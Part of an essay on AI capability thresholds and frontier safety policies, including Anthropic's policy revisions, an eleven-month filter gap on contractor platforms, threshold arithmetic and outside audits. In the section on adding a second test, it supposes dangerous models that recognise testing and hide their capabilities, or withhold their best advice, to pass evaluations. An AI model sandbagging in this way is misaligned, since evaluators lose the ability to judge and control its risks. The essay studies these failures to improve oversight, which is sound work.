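Two of these changes came at suspicious times. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it first had to meet that standard for Opus 4. It called the revision minor because the policy had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a state.

The change of May 26, 2026, is more serious. The Next Web reports that the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people to develop new weapons, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In June, when Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not reached the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic might well have had to conclude that the model had reached the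 threshold.

Another criticism concerns companies' promises. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that the only binding commitment in the first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, was to pause development if its models outpaced its ability to keep them safe. According to the essay, Anthropic has since dropped this commitment. After rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, but a company can do that without any policy. Anthropic now lists separate, more demanding recommendations for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following them alone. Since April 2025, OpenAI has similarly reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

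Anthropic (2026) defends the changes by saying that it learned a great deal about the policy's shortcomings in more than two years of using it. Some early rules were clearly poor. One required tests with a safety buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic found that its methods couldn't predict that far ahead with any confidence. Testing every three months led to rushed work that might have underrated the models. The old definition of doubling was also ambiguous. By Cotra's calculation, researchers' productivity would have to rise at least fourfold before progress in capabilities doubled, so a company could reach one version of the threshold long before the other.

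Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax a rule, because otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one. He thinks the new weapons definition describes the main threat reasonably well, though he worries that it ignores other ways AI could help. He objects to how easily companies make such changes, especially when a decision is pending. He now expects a company to find a way around a threshold when the model that crossed it seems harmless, and to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed one even when it technically hasn't.

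Even a run of changes that mostly loosen the rules doesn't prove bad faith. A definition that is too strict causes trouble as soon as a harmless model meets it, which gives staff a reason to look for the mistake. If a definition is too lenient, the model passes, the company releases it, and nobody has the same reason to look again. Even if the early definitions were equally likely to err in either direction, an honest company that reconsidered them only when they got in its way would loosen them on average. Similarly, in Anthropic's survey of its researchers, the company followed up only the answers that implied more risk.

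Anthropic has not always interpreted its thresholds in its own favour. It applied ASL-3 to a model that had scored below the cutoff, and it declared the research threshold met although it did not think its newest model had met it. The criticism is strongest for the threshold on new weapons. The new definition may well be better, but Anthropic adopted it shortly before releasing a model that might have met the old definition. It could have applied both definitions to Mythos 5 and dropped the old one with the next model.

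### Eleven months without filters

The early alarm of May 2025 was supposed to result in filters that would stop people from using Anthropic's models to make a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, the filters did not check any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they had around 133 million exchanges with the models. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations.

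The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of suspicious requests, so nobody at Anthropic saw flagged conversations piling up. Without those records, Anthropic could not tell from the lack of flags whether there were no attackers or the filter was not working. A harmless test request that the filter should have blocked would have revealed the problem.

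Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even the relatively unskilled attackers the safeguards were meant to block. Anthropic concluded that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red-teamer (someone paid to try to make a model misbehave).

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had written on the platforms in those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations could have had either a peaceful or a harmful purpose.

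That is fairly reassuring, but red-teaming would have been ideal cover for an attacker, because red-teamers ask dangerous questions as part of their job. Even if none of 30 randomly chosen conversations was malicious, up to 35 of the 378 could still have been, at 95 percent confidence. Reading all 378 would have been a small task for a company of Anthropic's size. The search was also an alarm with an unknown hit rate, because Sonnet 5 may have missed some dangerous conversations.

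Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still changed its assessment of the February 2026 risk from "very low" to "low", because its report that month had not considered these platforms. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

In April 2026, an outside tip revealed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, their access included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without filters to block biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

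The earlier example of 1,000 models shows how much protection a gap like this can remove. A developer with a very low threshold catches 97 percent of the dangerous models, and one with a much higher threshold catches 63 percent. Suppose attackers get around the safeguards and cause 35 percent of the harm those safeguards were meant to stop. The developer with the low threshold then prevents 97 percent × 65 percent, or about 63 percent, of the harm. With working safeguards, the higher threshold would have prevented just as much harm and raised nearly 500 fewer false alarms.

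The loss depends on how many attackers would have found the unfiltered route, not on the route's share of all traffic. Determined attackers look for the weakest point, so even a small gap can matter a lot. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that it had other, similar problems it didn't know about.

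## How should a capability threshold be set?

A developer should start with one danger and one response to it, then work out how strong the evidence must be before that response is worth making. None of the numbers in this calculation will be exact, so it makes sense to use ranges and check whether the decision changes within them.

### From a danger to a decision

A capability threshold has to be specific enough to test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a model that "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability to cause severe harm by helping them build a biological weapon. Testing for that requires deciding how much help is meaningful and which weapons count. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives a clearer threshold for hacking. A model meets it if, from inside a network, it can write malicious code and move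 between machines, and standard security software probably won't detect this. Experts looking at the results should be able to agree on whether a model has crossed that threshold.

The response must be defined just as specifically, including who would make it. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models and an attacker needs only one of them. Filters at only one company would prevent no harm, so each company could calculate that its own filters aren't worth having, even though filters at all three would prevent all the harm. This is a real concern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined the safety policies of 12 AI companies and found that several measure risk relative to their competitors.

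Suppose a company fears that its new model could significantly help novices make a known biological weapon. It can filter questions about virology, also delay the release, or halt development. Before testing, its staff estimate a 2 to 20 percent chance that the model is dangerous. For a single model, this chance takes the place of the base rate. They also think failing to filter a dangerous model would be 50 to 500 times as bad as filtering a safe one.

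The threshold formula uses each pair of estimates to calculate the likelihood ratio at which the alarm should sound. With the least worrying pair, 2 percent and 50, the odds of safety are 49 to 1, so the critical ratio is 49/50, almost exactly that of a neutral score. With the most worrying pair, 20 percent and 500, the odds are 4 to 1 and the critical ratio is 4/500. The company should then filter unless the model gets a score that safe models produce more than 125 times as often as dangerous ones.

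The model gets a mildly reassuring score, which safe models produce twice as often as dangerous ones. That lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to between 1 and 11 percent. The company can compare this range with the break-even probability for each response. In the table, the cost ratios for a delay and a halt count only the additional harm each would avert compared with the response in the row above.

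| Response | Cost ratio | Break-even probability | Decision if the chance of danger is 1 to 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 50 to 500 | 0.2 to 2% | Yes, unless both estimates are near their lowest |
| Long delay | 2 to 20 | 5 to 33% | Depends on the estimates |
| Halt | 0.2 to 1 | 50 to 83% | No |

The company should filter and should not halt, even though its staff disagree about the exact numbers. Whether to delay is the only open question, so better estimates are worth paying for only if they help answer it. If more testing brought the chance of danger below about 5 percent, the company could release the model with filters without settling how costly a delay would be. If it has to decide at once, it should use its average estimates, a 5 percent chance of danger and a cost ratio of 10, and not delay.

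### Compute, capability or risk

A threshold can also measure different things. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare three kinds.

| Threshold | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training | Easy to measure and to forecast | Poor guide to what a model can do |
| Capability | The model can help a novice make a biological weapon | Testable, and closer to the danger | Ignores how many people would misuse the model and what would stop them |
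| Risk | At most a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack each year | Measures the harm itself | Nobody can estimate it reliably |

Koessler and colleagues would use compute only to pick out models for closer examination. Capability thresholds would trigger most safeguards, and risk thresholds would help set the capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a paper from an industry body set up by leading AI companies, takes a similar view, noting that a compute threshold can miss small models with dangerous abilities and flag many large, harmless ones for evaluation.

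When a threshold for training compute stays fixed while companies train larger models, it covers more and more models that are far from the frontier. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the figure dated from 2023, that tens of models would soon pass it, and that the European Commission had not committed to changing it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, recommend reviewing the figure regularly.

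For the models it does cover, the EU relies mainly on capability. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the Act, requires companies that follow it to define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years. They suggested, among other things, giving companies a quick way to show that a model shouldn't be covered, which would make compute the first of two tests.

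Risk thresholds are standard in older industries. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. But the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people varies by industry and country, from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

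To turn an acceptable risk into a capability threshold, a regulator needs a risk model, which traces how an ability would lead to harm. Suppose the regulator will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an AI model leads to a deliberately caused epidemic, and expects five groups a year to try to cause one. The model can then add no more than 0.02 percentage points to each group's chance of success. If a filter keeps nine in ten groups from getting the model's help, the limit rises to 0.2 percentage points, so the acceptable level of ability depends on the safeguards.

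No existing test can measure differences this small. The laboratory trial with 153 novices had a margin of error of more than 7 percentage points on its main result, and it measured performance on harmless tasks rather than attacks. Someone therefore has to judge which test results correspond to an added risk of 0.02 points. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

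Working through the risk model is still useful, because it exposes guesses that a capability threshold hides. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause a catastrophe and paid little attention to how likely that was. By the end of 2025 companies had made little progress. Stelling and colleagues gave all 12 a score below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would tolerate, partly because the policies used words like "severe" without saying how anyone would measure them. (These scores cover what companies have written down, and a company may be more careful in practice than on paper.)

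### How much trust a low threshold can lose

These calculations assume that people act on every alarm. If a low threshold produces so many false alarms that people stop responding, it may flag more dangerous models but lead people to act on fewer of them.

The earlier example of 1,000 models shows how much trust a low threshold can lose before it stops being the better choice. Fifty of the models are dangerous, the test has a d′ of 1.5, a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 100. If people heed every alarm, the low threshold of −0.36 results in about 766 units of harm, compared with about 1,982 for the high threshold of 1.18. If people instead ignore some alarms at random, they avoid the harm from the false alarms they ignore, but ignoring a true alarm does as much harm as a miss.

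With no alarms, the dangerous models would do 5,000 units of harm. If people heed every alarm, the low threshold prevents 4,234 of these units, after subtracting the harm from its false alarms, and the high threshold prevents 3,018, or 71 percent as many. So if people heed all of the high threshold's alarms, the low threshold is better as long as they heed more than 71 percent of its alarms. If they heed only 90 percent of the high threshold's alarms, the low threshold is better as long as they heed more than 64 percent of its alarms.

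The result depends on how bad a miss is. Keeping the same two thresholds but changing the cost ratio gives these figures.

| Cost ratio | Share of the low threshold's alarms that people must heed |
|---|---|
| 30 | 98% |
| 50 | 80% |
| 100 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 65% |

For the low threshold to be the better choice, the share of its alarms that people heed can't fall much below 65 percent, however bad a miss is. The low threshold catches about 48 dangerous models and the high one about 31. If people heed fewer than 31 in 48 of the low threshold's alarms, they act on fewer true alarms than the high threshold would have given them. So even someone who thinks false alarms hardly matter next to a catastrophe has a reason to care whether people believe the warnings.

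People probably lose trust gradually, in which case a threshold between these two may be best. Suppose the share of alarms that people ignore is half the false-alarm rate. They would then ignore 32 percent of alarms at the low threshold and 6 percent at the high one. The two thresholds would result in almost equal harm, about 2,120 and 2,160 units, while a threshold of 0.5 would result in about 1,690.

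In the laboratory experiments, most participants heeded only the same share of alarms as were true. If people responded this way, the high threshold would be better, but both thresholds would lead to more than 4,300 units of harm. Improving how people respond would then reduce harm far more than moving the threshold.

Nobody knows how much false alarms from AI evaluations would reduce trust, but the example shows how large the loss must be to justify a higher threshold. If missing a danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, people would have to ignore about three in ten of the low threshold's alarms while heeding nearly all of the high threshold's. They would have to ignore even more if they can tell strong alarms from weak ones, because the alarms they ignored would then mostly be false.

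### Adding a second test

A second test can remove many false alarms without raising the threshold of the first. Suppose the developer first screens models with the low-threshold test, which flags 97 percent of dangerous models and 64 percent of safe ones. The developer then gives every flagged model a better test, with a d′ of 3, which flags 98 percent of dangerous models and 17 percent of safe ones, and restricts only the models that both tests flag.

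If the tests make their errors independently, the combined hit rate is 0.97 × 0.98, or about 95 percent, and the combined false-alarm rate is 0.64 × 0.17, or about 11 percent. The developer gets about 47 true alarms and 104 false ones, so 31 percent of the alarms are true, compared with 7 percent for the screen alone. Total harm falls from 766 to about 360.

Giving every model the better test would reduce the harm further, to about 263, because a second test can't catch dangerous models that the screen has already passed. But with the screen, only about 656 models need the second test, which matters if that test is a laboratory trial costing $1.9 million. In this example, the screen is worth using if each extra test would cost more than about a quarter as much as a false alarm.

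The figures are much worse if both tests tend to be wrong about the same models. For instance, both might give high scores for textbook knowledge, so a harmless model with a lot of textbook knowledge would set off both. If the screen flags every safe model that the better test flags, the combined false-alarm rate is 17 percent, and only about 23 percent of the alarms are true.

Blind spots that hide dangerous models do more harm. Suppose 10 of the 50 dangerous models recognise when they are being tested and get the same scores as safe ones. Only about 1 of those 10 will set off both tests, compared with 38 of the other 40. The developer then misses 11 dangerous models instead of 2 or 3, and total harm rises to about 1,200 units, more than the 950 units from treating every model as dangerous. The developer might never notice, because it would have measured its tests' hit rates on models that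 didn't hide their capabilities.

The second test should therefore have different sources of error from the first. A second written exam would add little. A laboratory trial with volunteers shows whether the model's knowledge gives people practical help, though a model that withholds its best advice could still appear safe on both the exam and the trial.

The European Commission's code uses a safer two-stage process. Companies run lighter tests at chosen points, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute, and the results can lead to a full assessment. A full assessment must also take place before release, whatever the lighter tests found. If the lighter tests miss a danger, the full assessment may still catch it before the public gets the model, though later than it should have been caught.

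### A margin for weak testing and fast progress

An alarm set exactly at the dangerous level will usually sound too late, because testers don't uncover everything a model can do and can't test it continuously. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, developers currently cover the gap between tests with a safety buffer, measured in months or in effective compute (training compute adjusted for more efficient methods). They choose test results that would show the model is still at least that far from the threshold. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model without stronger safeguards if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, a phrase that has to be turned into a number before anyone can test against it.

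To allow for weak elicitation, the developer can measure how much a model's score rises as testers put in more work. Suppose a first attempt gives a score of 40, two more weeks raise it to 52, and another two weeks raise it to 56. The second gain is a third of the first, so if the pattern continues, the score will level off at about 58. The margin for elicitation is then 2 points above the latest result. If each round of work still adds 12 points, the developer has no sensible way to choose a margin and should keep testing.

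The margin for progress depends on how long it takes to notice a danger and respond. Suppose a developer's models gain 2 points a month on a test and become dangerous at a score of 70.

| What the margin has to cover | Months |
|---|---|
| Longest wait until the next test | 3 |
| Analysing the results | 1 |
| Building the safeguards | 4 |
| Ability that testers failed to bring out | 2 |
| Total | 10 |

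Scores rise 20 points in ten months, so the alarm should sound at 50. Even if a model passed 50 the day after a test, the safeguards would still be ready in time.

If progress then doubles to 4 points a month, the first three rows take up 32 points instead of 16. The hidden ability is still worth 4 points, so the alarm should sound at 34. A developer that keeps its old cutoff of 50 will have its safeguards ready four months too late. The code requires companies to estimate when they will reach the next tier of capability, and an estimated date that keeps moving closer is a sign that the margin is too small.

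The developer can also shrink the margin. At the original pace, testing every month instead of every three months would let it move the alarm from 50 to 54, and building the safeguards in advance would let it move the alarm to 58. Both changes cost money, but they reduce false alarms without adding any misses.

A developer can easily count caution twice when it adds a safety margin to a threshold. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin when the possible harm is severe or irreversible, which makes sense if the threshold doesn't already reflect that severity. But a developer that used a cost ratio to choose its threshold has already allowed for severity, so its margin should cover only the ability and progress that it expects its tests to miss. The code also tells companies to allow for safeguards that fail. Those failures don't make the model more capable, so they belong in the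 estimate of how much harm the response would avert.

### Cheap responses first

A model that scores 50 in this example is probably not dangerous yet, so the alarm at 50 should trigger a small step, such as starting to build the safeguards. Restricting the model can wait until the score is much closer to 70. Google DeepMind's early alerts work this way.

Many industries use two risk thresholds. They don't allow activities whose risk is above the upper one. If the risk is between the two, companies must reduce it until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. According to Koessler and colleagues, this approach began with a British law of 1974 and has spread to nuclear power, shipping and space flight, although critics call it vague and say it stifles innovation. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests that earlier,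 more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards might be sensible for AI that automates research.

The main objection to graded responses is that they help only if there is time to move from one to the next. If a model's abilities jump between two tests, it can go from the first threshold to well past the last before anyone checks. Some decisions also rule out later responses. A company that publishes a model's weights can't add a filter or delay the release afterwards, so it should make that decision using the threshold for its most burdensome response, and include the harm from every future use of the model. Where the company keeps control of the model, graded responses are the best protection against false alarms, because most of those alarms will then trigger a response that imposes little burden.

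### Publishing the probability

As with weather warnings, publishing the probability lets others apply their own thresholds, so a government could act at 2 percent even if the company would wait for 10 percent.

But the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports on a discussion in which experts from AI companies, governments and other industries warned that numerical thresholds can conceal value judgments and so look more objective than they are. They also doubted that aviation was a good model, since planes have a long accident record to learn from, while AI systems keep changing. Some replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

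Companies may also skew their estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a separate assessor estimate each step of a biological attack, from first idea to release. An assessor who sees only one step has less reason to aim for a particular answer. But small biases compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If five assessors each lower their estimate by a fifth, the combined probability is about a third of what it should be (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

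These are reasons to publish a range and the reasoning behind it, rather than nothing. A company that publishes only its verdict has still made the same value judgments and may have skewed the same estimates, but outsiders are less likely to notice.

### When a restriction should end

A company that restricts a harmless model may never learn of its mistake unless it tests the model again. It should therefore set a retest date when it imposes the restriction. A finding that a model is safe should also have an expiry date, because better tools can bring out abilities that the first testers missed.

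*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every finding should list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. For example, a finding that a model can't carry out a cyberattack might assume that the model has no access to certain software, and would lapse once the model gained that access. Under the European Commission's code, companies must update their report on a model after a serious incident or a material change in its abilities, and generally at least every six months if the model is among their most capable.

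A dangerous model that is tested repeatedly may eventually pass by luck. If each test catches 97 percent of dangerous models and the results are independent, a dangerous model that takes ten tests has about a one in four chance of passing at least once. A company that lifts a restriction after the first pass is therefore using a much weaker test than it seems to be. It should combine the new result with all the earlier ones, and retest the models it cleared as often as those it restricted. A restriction also shouldn't lapse just because nobody ran the test.

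Under the code, a company no longer has to protect a model against theft once anyone can download a more capable one. This follows the break-even rule, because guarding the weaker model then averts almost no harm. But one careless developer can end the requirement for every company with a less capable model, possibly before anyone has established that the downloadable model is safe.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

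A company that has just spent heavily on a model has a strong motive to judge a worrying result acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that tiers set beforehand prevent companies from adjusting their risk tolerance shortly before a release. The Frontier Model Forum adds that some safeguards take a long time to prepare, so developers need to know early what will trigger them.

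However, if crossing a fixed threshold triggers an expensive response, the company has a reason never to admit that a model has crossed it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report that this was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Under the old rules, reaching a higher threshold could have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund were at first unhappy that the company had dropped its commitment to pause, but concluded that honesty about its limits was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the change broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions.

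Legal penalties do little to change this incentive. Stelling and colleagues report that a California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own published framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic's recent revenue is about $180 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of revenue.

Setting a threshold is also difficult in practice because nobody knows what the right tests will be. Anthropic says in its current policy that it can't yet specify in detail, ahead of time, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This is hard to dispute, given how quickly tests have become saturated. But a company can change its tests while keeping the same definition of the danger, the same response and the same probability at which it will act. It can also fix the procedure for changing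 a threshold, for instance by applying any looser definition only to the model after next. The code requires companies to record how and why they changed their frameworks, which at least helps outsiders tell whether a change corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment.

### Outside review

The remaining problem is that the company interprets its own results. An outside reviewer with access to the private evidence can check whether the company followed its procedure and gave honest ranges. Koessler and colleagues would ideally have regulators define how much risk is acceptable, since the public bears most of the harm from a miss.

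Under its current policy, Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. It is unclear whether the company's November declaration, which rested on models it expected to build, meets the first condition. Anthropic must also arrange a public or private review whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which approves the reviewers, asks for one. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision.

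Outside review can give false reassurance if the reviewers depend on the company. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a formality and that companies could choose lenient auditors. They propose standard contracts, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and payment arrangements that don't make auditors depend on the companies they examine. They also describe four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out such an audit.

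Reviewers who examine the same scores as the company's staff will miss whatever the test misses, even if they are honest and well paid, so their agreement adds little evidence about the model itself. They add much more when they can run their own tests, as METR did before it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research.
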